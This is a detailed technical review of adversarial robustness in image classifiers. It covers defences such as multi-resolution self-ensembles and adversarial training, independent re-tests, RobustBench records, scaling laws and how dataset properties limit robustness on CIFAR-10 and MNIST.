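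The second part of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple classifier to each layer and found that an attack on the final layer barely affected the others. When the attack made the last layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classified it as a dog. They therefore combined the layers' predictions into a "self-ensemble" with a rule called CrossMax. The rule first shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then uses the third-highest score for each class across the layers, so an attacker gains nothing by making one layer extremely confident in a wrong answer.

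Under a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks, at 8/255, the four-resolution network alone scored 41.44% on CIFAR-10, a self-ensemble scored 53.12%, and three self-ensembles combined scored 71.88%. On CIFAR-100 the combination scored 48.16%, while the best network on RobustBench at the time scored 42.67%. A little adversarial training raised the combination's scores to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 results came from only 128 test images, so their standard error is nearly 4 points, and the adversarially trained combination's 4.4-point lead over the best RobustBench network could easily be chance. Chance would not explain a score of 72% without adversarial training, though.

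Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave other evidence for the design. They started from a plain grey image and changed it, with no limit on the size of the change, to raise the score for a class. The result looked like that class to a person, whereas attacks on ordinary networks usually produce noise. The two proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will also tend to be robust.

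Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the developers' public code and reproduced the AutoAttack results fairly closely. To check whether the attack was strong enough, they retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on this altered network. The attack found one in only 60% of these tests, so it was evidently missing many adversarial examples.

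The network's randomness was one cause, because it made the loss surface extremely spiky. CrossMax was another. When Zhang's team searched for adversarial examples on a copy of the network that used a plain average instead, and then gave those examples to the real network, they fooled it far more often than examples found on the real network directly. If CrossMax had moved the decision boundary further away, this detour should not have helped. With the strongest combination of attacks, they measured these accuracies on 100 images:

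| Dataset | Clean | AutoAttack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of the re-test reported accuracy near zero, but it contained an error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) pointed out that the changes could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

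Fort also ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version of the network and reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He argued that some of the successful attacks should not count against the network, because they also changed what people saw. At a lecture, the audience mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. This is a reasonable objection to the usual limit on the size of the changes, but the evidence is only two images, and the audience chose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial changes were recognisable.

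The two sides roughly agree on the numbers. Both 13.6% and 20% are less than half of the 48% first reported and well below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained network. But both are above the roughly zero that Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured for ordinary networks at this budget, so the architecture may have a small real benefit. Nobody in this exchange re-tested the highest-scoring versions, because the developers had not released those models or their training code.

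### High scores without an outside test

Some published results are still well above the rest. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, an online list of results, gives 82.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network with "stochastic local winner-takes-all" units. The best entry from any other method reaches 68.06%.

*Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* (Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis, 2021) describes a network that divides the units of each layer into small groups. In each group, one unit passes on its value and the others output zero. The network picks that unit at random, favouring units with higher values, so the same image can take a different path each time. Under an ordinary 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network scored 84.3%, while the same network with standard units and the same kind of adversarial training scored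 55.78%. This 28.5-point gap, if real, is a very large effect of architecture alone.

No other group seems to have published a re-test. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the 82.60%, but labels the network "Ours", so it is not independent confirmation. Panousis and colleagues checked for the effect of randomness by averaging each gradient over 20 runs, and the lowest accuracy they found was 79.00%. But Zhang's team found that averaging over more runs, up to about 100, strengthened their attack on a different randomised network. AutoAttack's black-box component is also an incomplete safeguard, because it compares scores before and after each change, and a random network's scores vary by chance. Some of the 82.6% is surely real, because the network was adversarially trained, but the advantage over standard units should count as unconfirmed.

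Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, instead changed the training procedure, letting classifiers guess a label and rewarding correct guesses. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. The gradients became smaller and less stable, which is gradient masking. In the paper's own tests, adversarial examples built against an ordinarily trained network still fooled the new one. The 56% therefore reflects that adversarial examples are harder to find with PGD, not that they are farther from the original images.

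They also combined this method with adversarial training and reported 36.27% accuracy under one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. They say the combination also did better against transferred examples and black-box queries, which masked gradients alone would not explain. These are the developers' own figures, and an adaptive attack by another team would be a better test.

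### Signs of a false advantage

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reasons:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Examples transferred from another network cut the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- A one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
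- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, as in the rounding example.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed much more often.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who may replace the whole picture can fool any classifier, unless it gives the same answer to everything.

A defence can pass some of these checks even when its score comes from masking. Unlimited attacks on the four-resolution network worked so well that they produced recognisable objects, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledged had seemed to be evidence against masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised treating the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network.

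Masking and real robustness can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy points to a mixture of the two. But the black-box result depends heavily on the network used to build the examples. In the transfer tests by Awad and colleagues, adversarially trained networks averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples built against ordinarily trained networks, but only 13.16% on examples built against other adversarially trained networks. A developer who tests a defence only with examples from an ordinary network may therefore miss the first sign on the list.

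## Adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, from 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training held up when other groups re-tested it, and it has produced the largest well-tested differences in robustness between networks. On RobustBench, for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has a robust accuracy of 0.0% and the best adversarially trained one has 73.71%. This is strong evidence that some networks are much more robust than others. But the two networks differ in size, training data and training procedure, so the comparison does not show which of these matters most.

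### How the 2017 method works

Mądry and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. During training, they attacked each image using PGD from a random starting point, with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

The outer update changed the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The most damaging alteration depends on the weights, so it could change after the update, and the worst-case loss might not fall. By Danskin's theorem, however, if the loss is smooth, the trainer can treat the worst alteration as fixed when computing the gradient, and a small step against that gradient will still lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly, since the network's output has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The loss on attacked images still fell consistently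 during training.

They compared this procedure with ordinary training and with training on examples from the one-step fast gradient sign method. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and on test images attacked with PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Narrow, clean | Narrow, PGD | Wide, clean | Wide, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 87.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
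| PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The wide network had the same architecture and original images in all three rows, so its rise from 3.5% to 45.8% comes from the training procedure. The inner attack had to be strong. After one-step training, the wide network correctly classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial examples, a higher share than of clean images, but it misclassified every image under PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that the one-step attack produces.

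The PGD-trained network also resisted most adversarial examples built against other networks. Examples built against an ordinarily trained copy reduced its accuracy only from 87.3% to about 86%, while those built against a separately trained robust copy reduced it to 64.2%.

Stronger attacks have changed the main result very little. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than 2 percentage points below the 2017 figure. The ordinarily trained network probably scored 3.5% rather than zero because PGD missed some adversarial examples, since a similar network scores zero under AutoAttack.

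Adversarial training can cause gradient masking under a norm it did not cover. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack of that kind. When they attacked it under the l2 norm, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change the digit a person sees. The network was much less robust to an attack that does not use gradients. Its first layer had learned to threshold the pixel values, and Mądry and colleagues suspected that this had hidden the gradient.

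### Why network size matters

A robust classifier has to put each training image and every allowed alteration of it on the correct side of its decision boundary, while an ordinary classifier only has to do this for the image itself. Under the l-infinity norm, the allowed alterations fill a box around the image. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the corners of their boxes, so the network needs a more complicated boundary and enough capacity to represent it.

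Mądry and colleagues started with a very small convolutional network on MNIST, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to classify both clean and attacked digits.

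On CIFAR-10 neither network collapsed. The narrow network's accuracy under attack was within about 2 points of the wide one's, but it lost much more accuracy on clean images, falling to 79.4%. The wide network also fitted the attacked training images much better. Its average loss on them was 0.0218, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class, while the narrow network's was 1.11.

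The wide network correctly classified nearly all of the attacked images it trained on, but fewer than half of the attacked test images. By this point its main problem was generalising to new images rather than a lack of capacity. This suggests a still larger network would gain little without more training data, and later results support this.

### The record by year

Most of the record-holding networks are WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra filters in each layer. In "WideResNet-34-10", the first number is the depth in layers and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in a basic ResNet. The table shows how the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench rose over time, using RobustBench's publication dates. Mądry's network therefore appears under 2018, when a conference published the work.

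| Year | Robust | Clean | Network | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | WideResNet-28-10 | Extra unlabelled images |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | WideResNet-70-16 | Larger network, with extra images |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | WideResNet-70-16 | Different data augmentation |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images |
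| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | Redesigned network blocks |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

Data augmentation randomly alters training images, for instance by cropping or mixing them, to make the training data more varied. The synthetic images come from generative models and resemble those in CIFAR-10.

Some of these steps combine several changes, and for those the last column gives only the most visible one. The redesigned blocks added 0.38 points, too little to mean much on a test set of 10,000 images. The larger gains came with more training images, bigger networks or both. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) rose along with robust accuracy at every step.

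The record has not changed since 2024. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks, none newer than 2024. The list includes only networks that someone has submitted, so a more robust one may exist elsewhere.

AutoAttack also seems to measure the robustness of most networks of this kind well. Scionis and colleagues ran a larger collection of attacks on 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and combined the best result for each image. Across the range of l-infinity budgets, AutoAttack achieved at least 98.6% of the whole collection's reduction in accuracy. They did not test the record holder, but it is a standard WideResNet without randomness or other obvious sources of gradient masking.

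### MeanSparse and the figure of 75.28%

Some sources give a higher record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28% and a mean of 53.44% for the 98 networks. The 75.28% is an AutoAttack score, but a stronger attack has since lowered it. One of the paper's figure captions wrongly gives the highest robust accuracy as 64%. The mean agrees with the AutoAttack scores on RobustBench.

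A WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse achieved that score. In a network that has already been adversarially trained, MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Its developers hoped this would block the small internal changes an attack causes while keeping most of the useful information. But it also makes the gradient zero for values near the average, as rounding does.

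RobustBench invites attacks designed for particular defences, and records the lowest robust accuracy found as well as the AutoAttack score. For MeanSparse, the lower figure comes from combining AutoAttack's PGD attacks with BPDA. The attack uses the real network to get its prediction but replaces the flat operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which gives the attack a direction to follow.

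| Dataset | Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points, and the adapted attack took the network below the robust accuracy of the original. The RobustBench results for CIFAR-100 are especially useful because they include a newer attack on the original network, which lowered its score by only 0.01 points. RobustBench does not name who ran the BPDA tests, so they may not be independent, but this matters less than it would for a favourable result because anyone can check that an adversarial example fools the network. The record is therefore 73.71%, from the WideResNet-94-16 without MeanSparse.

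Other entries' scores have fallen further. A network made by adding a neural ODE block (a layer defined by a differential equation) to an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack in 2021. Adversarial examples built against the original network reduced this to 64.20%. Repeated runs of Square Attack, along with one of the gradient-based attacks, lowered the k-winners-take-all network's score from 18.50% to 7.40%.

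### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each defended network with that of an ordinarily trained one. For 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, he found a published figure for exactly the same architecture. The defended networks were 7.92 points less accurate on average, with gaps from 2.18 to 15.76 points. Mądry's wide network lost about the average amount, falling from 95.2% to 87.3%.

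The gap in clean accuracy depends on which ordinarily trained network is the baseline. Bunzel used a figure of 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, taken from published work. The ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78%. A robust version from 2023, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.44%, which is 3.6 points below Bunzel's baseline and 2.3 points below RobustBench's.

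No one has published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-94-16, the record holder's architecture. For the slightly smaller WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel substituted the accuracy of a related network, 95.34%. The record holder's 93.68% is only 1.7 points lower, but the comparison is inexact.

Combining an accurate network with a robust one can recover more clean accuracy. The best such combination on RobustBench, MixedNUTS, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images scores 93.25% and 70.69% on its own, so the combination gains about 2 points on clean images and loses about 1 point under attack.

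The accuracy lost to robust training also varies with the dataset and the budget. Comparing only networks with the same architecture, Bunzel found an average loss of 4.04 points for CIFAR-10 networks defended against l2 changes of 0.5, and 13.96 points for CIFAR-100 networks at the l-infinity budget of 8/255. These averages come from only nine and ten networks, respectively, but they suggest that robust training reduces accuracy more when there are 100 classes, even when the images are the same size.

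### Scaling laws for robust training

The current record holder came from an attempt to predict how much this method would gain from larger networks and datasets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. Each training step included a ten-step PGD attack, and the networks were trained to be accurate on both clean and attacked images.

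They fitted the results to a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the constants A, B, α, β and E from the training runs.

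Poor synthetic images make both B and E larger. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a score for how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones. A score of zero means no measured difference. In their formula, B and E each grow as a power of 1 + FID. They estimated the basic constants from one generator and the effect of quality from three more, and the formula then predicted the results for two generators they had left out.

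The fit also estimates how best to divide computation between network size and number of images. With good synthetic images, the best number of weights grows roughly as the 0.48 power of computation, and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. With 100 times as much computation, the best network is therefore about 9 times as large and the best dataset about 11 times as large. Adding poor images helps less. A separate estimate for the worst images gave powers of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go into a larger network.

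By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 that reached 70.69% in 2023 was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a WideResNet-82-8 on more data. It has 79 million weights, less than a third as many as the WideResNet-70-16, and reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that the formula works near the range of the original experiments. They then used more computation to train the WideResNet-94-16, which reached 73.71%.

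Even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the predicted loss does not fall below about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

That estimate extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, so the exact figure is not very reliable. It is also based on WideResNets all trained in much the same way. A better architecture or training procedure could change the constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues called for progress on both. The conclusion that returns are diminishing is more reliable, since the record network already needed over 10²¹ operations to gain 3 points.

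Howe and colleagues found that making language models larger does not, by itself, reliably make them more robust. The result is similar for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where making Mądry's network ten times as wide raised its accuracy under PGD only from 0.8% to 3.5%. Adversarial training of a language model would also take a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. Training their CIFAR-10 network already took at least a fortieth of the computation needed for ordinary training of a language model with 6.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens (pieces of text). They cite several researchers who have discussed whether making such large models robust is impractical or even futile.

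### Images that people also misread

A robust accuracy of 100% may also be impossible because a change of up to 8/255 could alter what some images show. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and often hard to recognise even before an attack. If an attack turns a blurred horse into something that looks like a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is arguably right, but the test counts that label as wrong.

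Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens. The record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the altered versions. The three people then labelled the originals, and on average they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images.

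An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The others no longer showed any recognisable object.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would classify 90.46% of all the altered images correctly, assuming no human mistakes on the 7,371 that the network classified correctly. This is close to the 90% limit from the scaling laws, and they took the agreement as support for both estimates.

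The agreement could be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the team, and they looked at images designed to fool a network rather than a person. Assuming that they would score perfectly on the other 7,371 images probably overstates human accuracy slightly. The study does show that some of the network's failures were on images that were no longer valid. But 1,902 of the failures, or 72%, were on images that remained valid, so most of the gap between this network and perfect accuracy is a real weakness.

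Of the network's 2,629 errors under attack, 632 were on images it had already misclassified before the attack, when its accuracy was 93.68%. The attack caused the other 1,997.

### Training procedure, size and data

RobustBench lists enough networks to estimate roughly how much each cause contributed to the rise from 0% to 73.71%. The first 44 points came from PGD training. Mądry's network was trained without extra images, and its architecture was similar to that of the ordinarily trained network that scores 0%.

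Later changes to the training procedure added about 14 points. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reached 58.04% with the same WideResNet-34-10 architecture and no extra or synthetic images. These changes can involve a different loss or attack schedule, or averaging the weights over the course of training. But *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, a different defence from 2020, scores only 0.26% with the same architecture and no extra images, so the choice of procedure alone makes a difference of almost 58 points.

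The other 16 points or so came mainly from larger networks and more data. Size alone had a small effect once the network was large. *LAS-AT* (2022) trained two networks with the same procedure and no extra images, and the WideResNet-34-10 reached 56.26% while the WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.61%. Extra images had a much larger effect, raising a WideResNet-70-16 from 57.14% to 65.87% in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020).

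Network size affects robustness more when the difference in size is large and there is plenty of data. Two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each trained networks of three sizes with the same number of synthetic images. The smallest was PreActResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network.

| Synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
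|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

In both rows, the largest network was about 7.5 points more robust than the smallest. So networks given the same robust training can differ in robustness, but this gap is far smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training.

These shares are approximate because the causes depend on one another. More data helps more when the network is large enough to use it, and in Mądry's experiments, making a network wider did little without adversarial training. Adding the improvements in a different order would change how many points are credited to size and data. But adversarial training would still account for most of the rise, since it reached 58% with only the original CIFAR-10 images and a network that is small by current standards.

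## MNIST, CIFAR-10 and altered copies of both

The record-holding networks described above all classify CIFAR-10, and the same training method gives very different results on other datasets. The MNIST network from Mądry's group had a robust accuracy of 89.3% against perturbations of up to 0.3, but their wide CIFAR-10 network had only 45.8% against perturbations of up to 8/255, about a tenth as large.

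This is evidence that datasets differ in the robustness they allow, but it is hard to interpret because recognising digits is a different task from recognising photographs, and the two networks had different architectures. Clean accuracy differs much less. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, noted that the best clean accuracies on the two datasets were within 3 percentage points of each other. They then ran a better-controlled comparison, altering the pixel values of each dataset while keeping the pictures recognisable and the labels the same.

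### Altered pixel values

Most MNIST pixels are black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take many values in between. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST with an operation they called saturation, which replaces each pixel value x with

sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At level p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, so a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. At an infinite level, every value is 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards 0.5, so 0.6 becomes 0.52 at level 1.

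They trained new networks on each version and tested them on that version, so no network was tested on a kind of image it hadn't been trained on. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-4s, and the attack is PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
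| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by 46 points between level 1 and level 16, although the labels, number of images, architecture and training method stayed the same. The attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 42 points on the original images and by half a point at level 16. (The paper's text gives 79.7% robust and 80.0% clean accuracy for level 16, but its table lists those values for higher levels.)

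The data also mattered more than the size of the network. The wide network had a robust accuracy of 43.2% on the original images, while a network with layers one sixteenth as wide reached 65.0% at level 16.

However, saturation did not reduce the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. At saturation level 16, the adversarially trained network was 13 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained one, compared with about 10 points on the original dataset.

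The most extreme version is easy to defend. If every pixel is 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 cannot move any of them past 0.5, so a classifier that first rounds each pixel recovers the original image exactly. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its clean accuracy. The protection is real because every pixel is far from the point where its rounded value changes, unlike the input in the earlier example of gradient masking.

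An attack budget always has to be judged against the data, so its relative size is one of the ways in which datasets differ. On saturated images, 8/255 is tiny compared with the gap between black and white, and one could object that saturation therefore weakens the attacker instead of improving the data. This does limit the practical value of the result. Saturating ordinary photographs in order to classify them helps much less, because the attacker can alter a photograph before it is saturated and push pixels near the middle to the other side.

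Ding and colleagues also made MNIST less black and white by blurring the edges of the digits. They averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the brighter of the original and averaged values. With a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on a version with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, 95.1% on the original, and 83.1% on the most blurred version. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was between 98.5% and 99.3% on every version.

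These tests used PGD with 40 steps for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and stronger attacks might lower some of the figures. Gradient masking cannot explain the result on rounded MNIST, though, because Ding and colleagues also trained a network on it with a method that proves robustness. That network had a clean accuracy of 97.65%, and only 3.00% of the rounded test images lacked a proof of correct classification. The same method left 37.70% of the original MNIST images without a proof. The share of images without a proof is an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause, so the two datasets may differ less in actual robustness than in what the method can prove.

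### Harder to classify but easier to defend

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Ding and colleagues compared it with a copy that keeps only the outlines, made with a standard edge detector. The copy contains less information, and an ordinarily trained network classified it less accurately, at 88.3% compared with 92.7% for the full pictures. After adversarial training, both robust accuracy (86.6% compared with 65.3%) and clean accuracy (87.2% compared with 81.2%) were higher on the outlines.

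So a task that is harder under ordinary training can be easier under attack, and a robustness score on one dataset is a poor guide to the score on another. Ding and colleagues found that even brightness matters. They raised every CIFAR-10 pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, which makes images lighter or darker, as a different camera setting might. Accuracy under ordinary training hardly changed, but clean and robust accuracy under adversarial training both varied considerably.

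### Two explanations that were not enough

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons why saturation helps. One is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can only lighten a black pixel or darken a white one, but can do either to a grey pixel. Across an image's 3,072 values, full saturation therefore shrinks the space of allowed changes by a factor of nearly 2^3,000.

Letting the attack move pixel values below 0 and above 1 made almost no difference to robust accuracy, although it should have removed the advantage if this were the cause. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original. The largest drop was on rounded MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

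Saturation also moves images of different classes further apart, which should make it harder to push one across a decision boundary. Ding and colleagues measured this by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours from other classes and averaging the smallest distances. Greater distance went with greater robustness. To test whether distance was the cause, they reduced the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until both had the same average distance as a blurred version, 7.12. Robust accuracy was then 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for the rounded ones.

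Euclidean distance therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The attack's budget was set in l-infinity distance, so a different measure might explain more.

The wide network correctly classified 90.3% of the attacked training images from the original CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of those from the level 16 version. The gap between the two versions was much larger on test images, at 36 points, so saturation mainly helped the network generalise. Bartoldson's group later reached 73.71% on unaltered CIFAR-10 with a larger network and far more images, so 43.2% was not the limit for that dataset. Comparing datasets under one training method shows how robust the method makes networks on each, which can be well below what the data would allow.

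### A label that depends on one pixel or on all of them

Ding and colleagues gave a theoretical example in which the limits on robustness differ between two tasks, even though each has a perfect classifier. Suppose an image has d pixel values, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For the numbers below, d is 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 8/255.

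In one task, the label is 1 if the first pixel is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can shift a pixel by at most ε can change a perfect classifier's answer only if the first pixel is within ε of 1/2. The probability of this is 2ε, or about 6.3%, so even a perfect classifier fails on that share of inputs.

In the other task, the label is 1 if the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. The attacker can now move every pixel in the same direction and shift the sum by dε, which is about 96. The sum itself rarely strays far from d/2, because high and low pixels largely cancel out. Ding and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier fails on at least

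1 − 1/(4dε²)

of inputs, which is about 92%. The true figure is higher, because their proof uses a variance of 1/4 for each pixel and the variance of an evenly distributed pixel is only 1/12. The standard deviation of the sum is then 16, so the attacker can shift it by six standard deviations and change the answer on practically every input.

A reversible transformation can turn either task into the other. The best possible clean accuracy stays the same, because a classifier can undo the transformation before deciding, but robustness changes because the transformation alters how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes.

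In both tasks, an altered input that crosses the boundary belongs to the other class under the rule that defines the labels. The perfect classifier gives the right answer, which counts as wrong only because the test keeps the original label. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 photographs that people misread may be similar cases.

### Data on which every classifier is vulnerable

Three papers from 2018 prove that for certain kinds of data, no architecture or training method can prevent adversarial examples. All three rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which any set that contains a substantial share of the probability lies close to almost every point.

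If the northern half of a globe of radius 1 is extended by 0.1 along the surface, it covers 55% of the globe. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, extending half the surface by the same distance leaves at most one part in seven million uncovered.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied this to classifiers. Suppose a classifier labels at most half of such a sphere "cat". The region with other labels then covers at least half the sphere, and by a known theorem, any region of this size grows at least as much as a half-sphere does. Almost every point labelled "cat" is therefore within 0.1 of a point with a different label. This holds for any shape of decision boundary, so the result applies to every architecture.

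The result depends on how the images are spread out. If real cat pictures cluster in a small region, where they are V times as dense as they would be if spread evenly, the share of safe images can be V times as large. If V is above seven million, the theorem no longer guarantees any adversarial examples at a distance of 0.1.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube and not a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image from a class that takes up at most half the space is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

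1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube. Ding and colleagues worked out a related bound for evenly distributed images in ten equally common classes. With an l2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can fool any classifier that has perfect clean accuracy on at least 94% of them.

The theorem is much weaker under the l-infinity norm. At a budget of 8/255 and with U equal to 1, the formula gives a negative probability, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues explained that this is not just a flaw in their proof, because some sets in the cube grow about as slowly as the bound allows. In the one-pixel task, for example, attacks can fool a perfect classifier on only 6.3% of inputs.

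### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assumed that a generative model produces each image from a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. If a small change to the numbers causes only a small change to the image, the concentration of the normal distribution carries over to the images. When no class makes up more than half the data and the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, at least 80% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently, for any classifier.

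They estimated the bound for real datasets by training a generator with 100 random inputs on each. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that a change no larger than a tenth of an image's norm can alter any classifier's answer on at least a quarter of images. For SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the corresponding limit is 36% of the norm. By this theory, too, the two datasets allow different amounts of robustness, although part of the difference may come from how smooth the two generators happened to be.

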